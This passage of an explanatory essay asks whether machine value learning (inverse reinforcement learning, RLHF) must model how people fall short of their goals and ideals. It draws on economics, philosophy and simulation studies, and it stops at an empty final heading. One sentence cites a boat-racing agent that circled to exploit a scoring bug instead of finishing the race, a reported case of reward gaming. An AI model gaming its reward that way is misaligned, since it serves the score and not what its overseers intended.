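# Whether value learning should model the gaps between human goals, actions and ideals

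## How machines learn values from behaviour, and the question this raises

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer people's values from evidence about them, instead of having a programmer write them down. Much of this evidence is behaviour, which can mislead. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A machine watching this person could learn to predict almost perfectly when they will smoke, but what should it conclude that they value? If it treats the smoking as a record of their preferences, it will conclude that they value smoking, and a machine built to help would then keep them supplied with cigarettes. To give weight to the wish to quit, it needs some account of why the person keeps smoking despite that wish.

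Quitting is a goal here, meaning something the person is trying to bring about, whether or not their actions serve it. People also have ideals, which are standards for their goals and conduct that they endorse on reflection but may fail to live by. Someone who smokes contentedly, with no plan to stop, may still think they ought to care more about their health. Both people have a shortfall, a gap between action and goal or between goal and ideal. The question is whether a machine meant to serve people must model how and why they fall short. This question is most pressing for systems meant to serve the collective interest, meaning what is good for a group as a whole.

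Writing the values down by hand would avoid the problem, but this is hard even for small tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to write a scoring rule for this task, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a program trained to maximise its score never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it collect points by going in circles and crashing.

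### Rewards, policies and planners

Research on value learning borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to get the highest score it can. A reward function determines the score by assigning a number to each action in each situation, and it formally represents a person's values. A policy is a rule giving what an agent does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add a planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π. The planner includes everything rational, biased or confused about how a person pursues what they value.

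The smoker's policy might be to light a cigarette after dinner every evening. A reward function that scores smoking highly produces this policy if the planner always picks the highest-scoring action. A reward function that scores a life without cigarettes highly also produces it if the planner gives far too much weight to the next ten minutes. The person would want opposite kinds of help in these two cases. A machine that sees only the policy has to assume something about the planner before it can infer anything about the reward.

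### Choice as evidence of preference

Economists faced this difficulty long before machine learning. At the end of the nineteenth century, most of them held that people choose what gives them the most pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that no one could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that economists should use only the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. A preference inferred from someone's choices is called a revealed preference, while one they report when asked is a stated preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports that Samuelson's proposal was influential, but that economists have largely not adopted it and the usual understanding today is that a preference is a mental evaluation.

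If preferring something just means choosing it, then the smoker prefers to smoke, and there is no gap between preference and action to model. If a preference is an evaluation, each cigarette is only evidence about it, and the machine needs a theory that connects the two. Machine learning researchers have mostly kept the practices of the revealed-preference tradition. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find these practices in work on recommender systems, for example, where many papers assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

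The most direct descendant of that tradition is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and searches for a good policy. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Assuming that the behaviour is optimal fixes the planner in advance, so only the reward is unknown. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, any behaviour is optimal under a reward function that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb that picks a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

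A machine trained only to copy what people do, without learning a reward function, would copy the smoker's smoking too. A machine that has learned what people are after can in principle do better than they do, or act sensibly in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. Learning a reward function from behaviour also works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a model of travellers' route preferences in Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips, as the largest published real-world application they know of. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Route choice is an easy case, though, because most drivers want to get where they are going and few later wish they had been stopped.

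### What noisy rationality assumes

Since nobody behaves optimally all the time, most later work on IRL relaxes the assumption. It supposes that people choose better options more often and err only at random. This is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after a distribution in physics, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give its usual form:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here c is a choice and E[U(c)] is its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely each is. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing the expression by its sum over all the options gives the actual probabilities. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0, they are equally likely to choose any option. As β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best one. In between, they make mistakes, but worse mistakes are rarer.

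With only two options the formula can run backwards, from how often someone chooses to how much they value. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B and taking logarithms gives

U(A) − U(B) = ln(P(A) / P(B)) / β

Suppose a machine watches the smoker for 100 evenings, and the smoker lights up on 90 of them and abstains on 10. The odds of smoking are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. With β set to 1, the machine infers that smoking is worth 2.2 units more to this person than abstaining; with β set to 2, it infers 1.1 units more. The observations fix only the product of β and the difference in utility, so the size of the unit is arbitrary, which is harmless in itself. But no positive β can change the sign of the difference, so the machine always infers that the person values more whatever they do on more than half of the evenings. It treats the ten evenings without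 a cigarette as errors, even though the smoker did what they had been wishing to do on those evenings.

Economists arrived at the same formula independently. Daniel McFadden derived it in 1973 for single choices, as the multinomial logit model, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to choices that unfold over time. In the economists' model, people make no mistakes. They always take the option that is best given their tastes, including passing tastes that the observer cannot see. If those passing tastes follow a particular statistical distribution, the choices look random to the observer in just the way the formula describes. In the machine-learning version, the randomness comes from a bonus that the model adds for varied choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models yield the same policy when their scales match, so no record of situations and actions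 could distinguish them. The ten evenings might therefore be slips, or evenings when the smoker did not much want a cigarette, but neither model allows the other ninety to be the mistakes.

Researchers still usually assume that people act close to optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this assumption "a big limitation" when the person is still learning to act well. They model someone whose choices improve with experience, and prove that a machine can recover the person's preferences with guarantees in some such settings, but that no guarantee is possible in others.

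### Learning from comparisons

Many people have used a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a close relative of IRL. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, and developers fit a reward model to their choices and train the system to score highly on it. Christiano and colleagues developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A neural network learned a reward function that fitted these choices, and the program trained on that reward while more comparisons came in. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had a good scoring rule.

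The same noisy-rationality formula links raters' picks to rewards, with the rewards added up over each clip. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. They also assume a 10% chance that a rater picks at random, because raters make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is far better. The worse clip therefore always has at least a 5% chance of being picked. This allows for careless mistakes, but not for a rater who errs in the same direction every time.

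*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. About 40 contract labellers wrote sample answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. In this model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. If labellers choose one answer three times out of four, its reward should be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then tuned the language model towards answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred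 times its size.

RLHF learns from comparisons instead of observed behaviour, and a comparison is closer to a stated preference than to a revealed one. The smoker, if asked to compare a month with cigarettes and a month without, might well choose the month without. So RLHF can pick up wishes that behaviour hides, depending on who answers and what they are judging. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. The labellers also had to guess the intentions of users they had never met, and any two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time. A single reward model has to treat their disagreements as noise, whether they came from inattention or from a real difference in values.

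### The argument for modelling shortfalls

Both methods, then, learn about values through an assumption about how people choose, and in its usual form the assumption has room for random error only. The argument that this is not good enough, and that value learning must do better, has five premises:

1. People fall short of their goals and ideals.
2. They do so systematically, so a learner that allows only for random error infers the wrong values.
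3. A capable system that acts on the wrong values does harm.
4. Researchers can model the shortfalls well enough to correct the inference.
5. No method that skips the model serves people as well.

The conclusion is that value learning must model the shortfalls.

Evans and colleagues argue that people err systematically, meaning that their mistakes recur in the same direction. They trace these errors to persistent false beliefs, poor planning and biases such as giving in to immediate temptation. Random errors tend to cancel out as observations accumulate, but systematic ones do not, so watching the smoker for a hundred more evenings would only strengthen the machine's wrong conclusion. Systematic errors also do not cancel out across a population if most people err the same way, so a machine designed to serve the collective interest faces the same problem. The harm depends on what the system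 can do. A program that forecasts tobacco sales does smokers little harm if it is wrong about what they value, but one that does their shopping or advises a health ministry would do them more harm.

Most of the dispute is over the last two premises. If the fourth is false, nobody can do what the conclusion recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this premise for any learner that has only behaviour to go on. They prove that such a learner cannot separate values from mistakes without assumptions that observation does not supply. If the fifth is false, the recommendation is unnecessary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this premise because they would align AI systems with norms that people agree on for each system's role, and not with anyone's preferences, however well inferred.

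## The differences between actions, goals and ideals

A person's action falls short of their goals when another available action would have served those goals better overall. A goal falls short of their ideals when they would judge, on reflection, that they ought to pursue something else. Someone can therefore pursue a goal very effectively and still fall short of their ideals, if they would not endorse that goal on reflection.

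### How actions fall short of goals

*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) describes bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects to what economists have built on this list. The list is still a good classification, because each missing item leads to a different kind of shortfall.

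Lack of information leads to false beliefs. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, imagines a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who chooses a worse snack over a mince pie because they don't know that mince pies are meat-free. Limited cognitive ability leads to poor planning. Infante and colleagues note that suppliers in some energy markets sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Lack of attention leads to slips. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, mention American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Lack of self-control leads to weakness of will, in which someone knows what would serve their goal but does something else, as when a smoker who wants to quit keeps smoking.

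The vegetarian, the energy customer and the pedestrian would all act differently if someone pointed out their error, but the smoker already knows everything they could be told. Weakness of will is therefore the hardest of the four to identify, because an observer cannot find it by comparing someone's beliefs with the facts.

Complete information is a demanding standard for judging whether a choice was a mistake. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim prefers a narrower one. He counts a choice as a mistake only if it rests on a view of the options that conflicts with information the person had, and they would otherwise have chosen differently. Suppose a patient takes a drug with an undiscovered side effect. By Bernheim's standard the patient made no mistake, but the action still fell short of their goals. A machine inferring those goals needs the complete-information standard,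 because otherwise it could wrongly conclude that the patient wanted the side effect.

### How goals fall short of ideals

Some goals fall short of a person's ideals because the person has never examined them. Someone might work long hours for a promotion that they would give up if they thought about it and realised they wanted it only to outdo a sibling. Other goals fall short in ways the person already recognises, as when someone believes they ought to visit an ageing parent but doesn't intend to go. A machine could learn about the second kind of gap by asking the person, but to learn about the first kind it would have to predict what the person would conclude if they reflected.

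The evidence for this gap is also of a different kind. Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, about what people value for its own sake, from indirect judgements, about what will lead to it. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box over a red one because she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. It holds pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Her mistake is in her indirect judgement about the boxes, not in her direct judgement about fruit. Bernheim argues that the mistakes found in behavioural economics are all in indirect judgements, and that an analyst who thinks someone likes the wrong things merely disagrees with them about what makes a good life.

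If he is right, the large literature on human bias supports the claim that people's actions fall short of their goals, but not the claim that their goals fall short of their ideals. The only standard for calling someone's goal deficient is that person's own ideals, so a machine that did so would need evidence of those ideals.

### Cases that strain the definitions

A smoker who wishes to quit and one who smokes contentedly may smoke the same amount, but what they would choose in advance can distinguish them. Bernheim describes a party guest who drinks wine and says she wishes she could stop drinking so much. He argues that if she is sincere, she would choose soda if she could commit herself beforehand. A smoker who would gladly let someone lock the cigarettes away has the goal of quitting. One who would refuse, but thinks they ought to care more about their health, has only the ideal. A smoker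 who would refuse and sees nothing wrong with smoking has no shortfall, however much smoking harms them, unless they are mistaken about the facts.

Someone who praises charity but never gives is harder to classify. If they intend to give but keep putting it off, they are weak-willed, and their actions fall short of a goal. If they believe they ought to give but don't intend to, their goals fall short of an ideal. If they praise charity only to win approval, they are a hypocrite whose actions serve their goals, and a machine that gave their money away would be acting on a value they do not hold. They may also admire charity without thinking they ought to give, just as people admire mountain rescuers without thinking they ought to join them.

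The bank statements look the same in all four cases. Asking people helps only partly because, as Bernheim points out, they are tempted to give answers that reflect well on their character, and even honest people will give a flattering answer if they have convinced themselves it is true. An offer to start donations next year would probably attract the procrastinator, but it would be less useful for distinguishing the person with an unmet ideal from the hypocrite, since both might decline.

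Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has adjusted it to fit poor circumstances. For example, a woman who grew up where girls did not go to school may say she has never wanted an education. Her actions serve her goals. If she has lowered her ideals as well, her goals also live up to her ideals, and there is no gap under the definitions. Yet a machine that served her current goals would help to keep her without an education. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, report that feminist and critical race scholars reject taking preferences at face value under such conditions, because unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and risk.

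The definitions could cover her case if "on reflection" included reflection after living with better options. But what someone would want in very different circumstances can be a poor guide to what is good for them now. Thoma gives the example of a person who would no longer want to read and learn if they already had all publicly available information. That isn't evidence about whether they should read today. Adaptation can also be healthy, as when an injured runner comes to love swimming.

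People who seem to have adapted to a hardship may not have. People who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, report being about as happy as everyone else, but Bernheim notes that they are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. He suspects that they have changed what they mean by a middling score on the happiness scale. If so, their goals have not adapted, and a machine that relied on satisfaction ratings would miss how much they want the reversal.

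Finally, people sometimes have not yet formed a preference. This differs from an ordinary shortfall, such as ordering an unfamiliar dish and hating it, where the diner had the goal of enjoying dinner but a false belief about how to achieve it. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A newcomer to classical music who happens to begin with Bach may come to prefer Bach for that reason, so a machine that chose the first record would be helping to create the preference it was trying to learn.

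### Which desires are a person's own

An ideal is something a person endorses on reflection, and philosophers disagree about what endorsement is. Harry Frankfurt explained it through desires about desires in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. Frankfurt gave most weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

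A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) describes Harry Frankfurt's two examples. An unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to win. A wanton addict has the same two desires but no preference between them. When both take the drug, only the unwilling addict has acted against the will they want to have. This suggests the simple rule that when a person's desires conflict, a machine should side with the one the person wants to act on.

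Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Including it in the conflict adds another competing desire without explaining why any of them should prevail. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, the same problem arises one level up. The higher-order desire also isn't always the better one. A gay man raised to be ashamed of his attraction to men may want to be rid of it, and later reject that wish rather than the attraction.

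Frankfurt had anticipated the regress, and held that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of their desires, so that no further question remains about the higher levels. But then the authority comes from the decisive commitment, which could attach to a first-order desire just as well. Watson instead distinguished what people desire from what they value, meaning what they judge to be good. Ideals are closer to values in his sense, since they are standards with reasons behind them. The difficulty remains, because the ashamed man may also judge his attraction to be bad. But unlike a bare wish, his judgement can rest on a false belief or a poor argument, so he has something to examine.

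Bernheim and Rangel encounter the same regress in economics. Suppose someone chooses a salad for tomorrow's lunch but, at lunchtime, chooses a burger. Asking them which choice should count doesn't resolve the conflict. They have to answer before lunch, at the same distance from the food as when they chose the salad, so their answer cannot show whether distance improves judgement. Their answer is also another choice, and giving it priority requires further justification.

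### Whether true preferences lie beneath the errors

Economists have argued about shortfalls in more detail than anyone else, because they traditionally measure welfare by what people choose, and people's choices depend on things that should not matter. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler that Infante and colleagues describe, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and then offered money for it valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

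Many behavioural economists respond with what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. It rests on five claims:

1. People's choices sometimes depend on features of the situation that have no bearing on their interests.
2. Such choices are mistakes, which come from limits of attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
3. Beneath the mistakes, each person has preferences that are consistent and do not vary with the situation.
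4. An analyst with a good model of the mistakes can recover those preferences.
5. Satisfying the recovered preferences makes people better off by their own lights.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose a method close to what a machine does when it infers a reward function by assuming a planner. They consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky options. They fit a psychological model to those answers, in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. Then they remove these distortions and let the physician act on the preferences that remain.

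Infante and colleagues accept the first claim. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity, because the options have an objective ranking by price. They deny that mugs or snacks have such a ranking. To show why, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter, and SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information.

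SuperReasoner knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but suppose these facts do not settle which is better overall. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever is in front, and he can follow it without breaking any rule of reasoning. So removing every error from Joe's thinking need not produce a preference that stays the same wherever the cake stands. Infante and colleagues argue that assuming otherwise means imagining an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology has no account of how such an agent would reason, and consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

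They press the point with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let a be the utility of $500,000, b the utility of $2.5 million, and zero the utility of nothing. If people maximise expected utility, their first preference implies

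a > 0.1b + 0.89a, and therefore 0.11a > 0.1b

while their second implies 0.1b > 0.11a. Both cannot hold. The psychological model explains the pattern by supposing that the step from 99% to certainty counts for more than the step from 10% to 11%, and purification treats this as a distortion to remove. But the experimenters told people the probabilities, and anyone asked to repeat them could do so. People choose as if they had misjudged the odds, without having misjudged anything.

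The best defense of purification is that it doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be the ones that would make a person's attitudes coherent, whether or not anything in the person's head could compute them. This answers the psychological objection, but it helps less with the mug and cake examples, because coherence requires a person to settle on one valuation but doesn't determine which one.

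Infante and colleagues allow a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. The physician may make the patient's answers consistent, because somebody has to choose a treatment, as long as nobody claims that the patient held those consistent preferences all along. A machine could do the same with a reward function, but it would then have no grounds for telling people they were mistaken when they departed from it.

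### Judging welfare from choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel try to do without hidden preferences. They describe each choice by the options and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time of day or the order of the menu. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Joe sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit in a cafeteria, but never takes liquorice when either is available, then cake and fruit are both better for him than liquorice, but neither is ranked above the other. The method often yields a range instead of a single number. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is worded, Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

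Before making these comparisons, the analyst sets aside choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and their other, sound choices contradict it. The visitor who steps in front of a car did not choose to risk death, because they did not notice the car, and their behaviour when they do look shows what they want. Evidence of misunderstanding can come from sources other than the choices, including brain science. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated use of an addictive substance makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction around cues associated with the substance. On their account, the analyst gives less weight to an addicted smoker's choice at the sight of a cigarette packet than to a commitment made away from such cues.

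Robert Sugden, one of the critics of purification, objects that this method still relies on preferences that hold across contexts, and only allows for gaps in them. Thoma defends the method. She argues that if true preferences are actual states of mind, people who choose inconsistently plainly do not have them, and that if they are what people would want under ideal conditions, they may not reflect what those people care about now. Her account does not need an inner rational agent. It starts from desires about the features of options, such as taste, health and cost, which people weigh when they choose, often with more than one reasonable weighting. If someone consistently chooses an option, that suggests it is better on every reasonable weighting, while inconsistent choices suggest that the person's desires do not determine which option is better.

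Her defence succeeds against Sugden's charge, but the method doesn't address much of the taxonomy. It handles false beliefs and slips well. When someone understands both options and chooses the salad in advance but the burger at lunchtime, Bernheim and Rangel decline to take sides. They observe that some would say choosing in advance protects judgement from temptation, and others that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. The method also leaves out ideals almost entirely. By its standard, a person who admires charity and understands it perfectly, but never gives under any conditions, has unambiguously chosen to keep the money.

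### Constructed preferences

Thoma's view that people weigh their desires when they need to choose comes from psychology. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others argued that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, instead of looking them up in a ranking they already hold. Kanwal and Tran summarise some of the evidence. People's preferences vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or price them, and more people support a medical treatment when they are told its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate.

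Bernheim now finds this view the most convincing. He writes that he may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite at the same moment, without any overall sensation of how well he is doing. He forms an overall judgement only when he has to decide something or answer a question, and whatever is salient then affects how he weighs these feelings. He concludes that "true preferences" are a fiction, though sometimes useful for predicting behaviour.

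This matters more when the constructed answers vary widely. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion converges on the standard one as a person's inconsistencies shrink, so an analyst who ignores small inconsistencies will be roughly right. Few people would say they prefer being hit by a car, however they were asked. But the students with mugs asked for more than twice what the others thought a mug was worth, and a machine that learned from only one group would treat an effect of the question as a fact about the students.

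Much of the idea of a shortfall still applies even if people construct their preferences. The vegetarian still misses a snack they would have enjoyed, and the energy customer still overpays, because neither error depends on a complete preference ranking. The idea of weakness of will applies only in part. A machine can record that the smoker's plan and action conflict, but the smoker has no stored ranking that shows which one reflects their preference. The idea of ideals may be less affected if people construct their preferences partly from their ideals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, propose that machines learn the evaluative concepts people use when they decide.

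When two choices conflict, neither has to be a mistake. Joe understands the cake and the fruit equally well on both days. A machine that treated one of his choices as bias would steer him towards a preference he never had.

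## Why treating mistakes as random noise misreads people

Joe's choices between cake and fruit may contain no mistakes, but other people repeatedly make the same mistake, judged by their own standards. A learner that assumes noisy rationality models errors as random, so it interprets a repeated mistake as a preference.

### A donut and a cafe

Suppose someone passes a donut shop and a cafe every evening and stops at one of them. The donut is worth 6 to them while they eat it and −4 a step later, when they feel sick. The cafe meal is worth 1 at the time and 4 a step later. They think both moments matter equally, so by their own totals the cafe is better by 3. But at the door, they give the later step only a third as much weight as the first.

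| | Now | A step later | Total | Value at the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 6 | −4 | 2 | 6 − 4/3 = 4.67 |
| Cafe meal | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 + 4/3 = 2.33 |

If their choices are otherwise noisily rational with β = 1, they buy the donut at odds of e^2.33, or about 10 to 1, which is about 91 times in 100. If they weighed both steps equally, they would buy it about 5 times in 100.

A learner that assumes noisy rationality takes the logarithm of the odds and estimates that the donut is worth about 2.3 more than the meal. The true difference is −3, so the learner has the order backwards. More data doesn't correct the error. The 95% margin of error shrinks from about ±0.7 after 100 evenings to about ±0.07 after 10,000, but the estimate stays around 2.3.

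### How a learner can have the wrong model

The learner calculates correctly but from wrong assumptions about how the person chooses, a problem called misspecification. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can be wrong about a person's available actions, information or long-term plans.

A learner that wrongly thinks someone could have done something may conclude that they preferred not to. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, finds that some mistakes about a person's options do much more harm than others. In the most extreme case, a robot is so wrong about the options that it interprets a person's feedback as the worst they could have given, and updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

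A learner can just as easily misjudge what a person knows or remembers. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. A learner that doesn't account for forgetting will infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords likes resetting them.

Long-term plans cause trouble because the reward may come long after the effort. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a writer with nine days to finish a paper, who cares about it but puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise is very confident that she values finishing less than avoiding the tedium of the work. When she does finish, its estimate returns roughly to where it started, because it can explain the whole sequence only by supposing that her choices are very noisy. Another learner allows for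 hyperbolic discounting, a steep preference for the immediate present that makes people postpone what they had planned to do. This learner never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper. A machine that acted on the first learner's estimate on the sixth day might have helped her drop the paper.

### Why good predictions are not enough

A learner can have the wrong values and still predict behavior accurately. The learner in the donut example predicts exactly the right number of donuts, 91 in 100 evenings, but because its values are wrong, it would also bring the person donuts.

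Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. One that infers the goal could in principle do better, but small errors in modelling the plan could bring it below 99%. If researchers choose between the two by predictive accuracy, they may well choose the one with the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans point to a precedent in language modelling, where simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on the tree structure that linguists find in sentences.

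Testing the learner in new situations would expose this error. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the person would take it, while the learner would predict that they'd carry on with the boring task. But new situations don't expose every error. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations. They argue that people judge whether he really values it by drawing on their experience of addiction, which is hard to write into a model.

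These are invented cases, so they establish that accurate prediction and correct values can come apart, but not how often they do.

### What happens when simulated people have biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage in simulations. They simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check a learner's answer. They started with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of whatever follows. They then changed one part of the equation at a time to create eight kinds of imperfect planner. One chose noisily, and the others misjudged their control over chance, were too optimistic or pessimistic, gave extra weight to losses, cared mostly about the best moment of an experience, or were short-sighted in one of three ways.

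The main test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A learner observed up to 30 actions and calculated the probability of each reward function. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that assigned all 64 the same probability would score ln 64, about 4.2. One that assigned a high probability to a wrong reward function could score much worse.

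Some learners that treated biased planners as noisily rational did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases did when the learner modelled them correctly. The same happened in a simulated driving task. In a simpler grid world, a short-sighted planner heads for a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see a distant one. The learner assumes the planner has seen both, and concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good or better.

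Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one, provided the learner models the bias correctly. This was true at some setting of every kind of bias except the extra weight on losses. In the driving task, a simulated driver had one of four reward functions and had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever reward function they had, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 it would have scored by assigning equal probability to all four. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the log loss fell to 0.690. Behaviour is informative only if people who want different things behave differently, and good planning can make them behave alike.

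In many cases, a learner that modelled the right kind of bias but got its strength wrong still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The donut example shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner is given that the donut is worth 5 more than the meal at the time, and has to infer only the value of what happens later. It infers from the person's choices that the donut is ahead by 2.33 at the door, so the later step must contribute −2.67 there. To estimate the later step's full value, the learner divides this by the weight it assumes the person gives that step. With the true weight of 1/3, the result is −8, and the cafe is better by 3. With a guess of 1/2, it is −5.33, and the cafe is better by 0.33. Any guess below about 0.53 puts the cafe ahead, whereas a learner that assumes noisy rationality uses a weight of 1 and puts the donut ahead.

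These results come from planners with a single, precisely defined bias, and in the best cases the learner had the correct model from the start. Real people have several biases at once, and nobody has a complete list of them. Chan and colleagues describe their work as an analysis, not a practical method. It is good evidence that a correct model would be valuable, but it doesn't show how to get one.

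### How accurate the model has to be

Value learning would be hopeless if it required a perfect model of people. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a guarantee that a better model leads to better inferences. Their first result is discouraging. When actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, they can construct, for any set of observations, a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose true reward function is far from the one the learner infers. But the construction puts the person's bias on exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, which would be a strange coincidence in practice.

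Their second result rules out such cases by assumption and gives a limit on the error:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

Here θ\* is the set of numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ is the learner's estimate of them, so the left side is the average squared error. D measures how far the learner's model of the person is from the person's actual behaviour. The constant c comes from the assumption, which is roughly that if changing a reward makes an action less attractive, changing it further doesn't make the action attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, halving D halves the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues found that the assumption fails in one simple navigation problem. The limit also guarantees little in the donut example, where the person buys 91 donuts in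 100 evenings and the learner's model, given the true totals, would predict 5.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players shifted from near-perfect play towards a program that imitated the ten people. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers could check it against the pad's known position, which they could not do with people's values.

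### Which errors are safe

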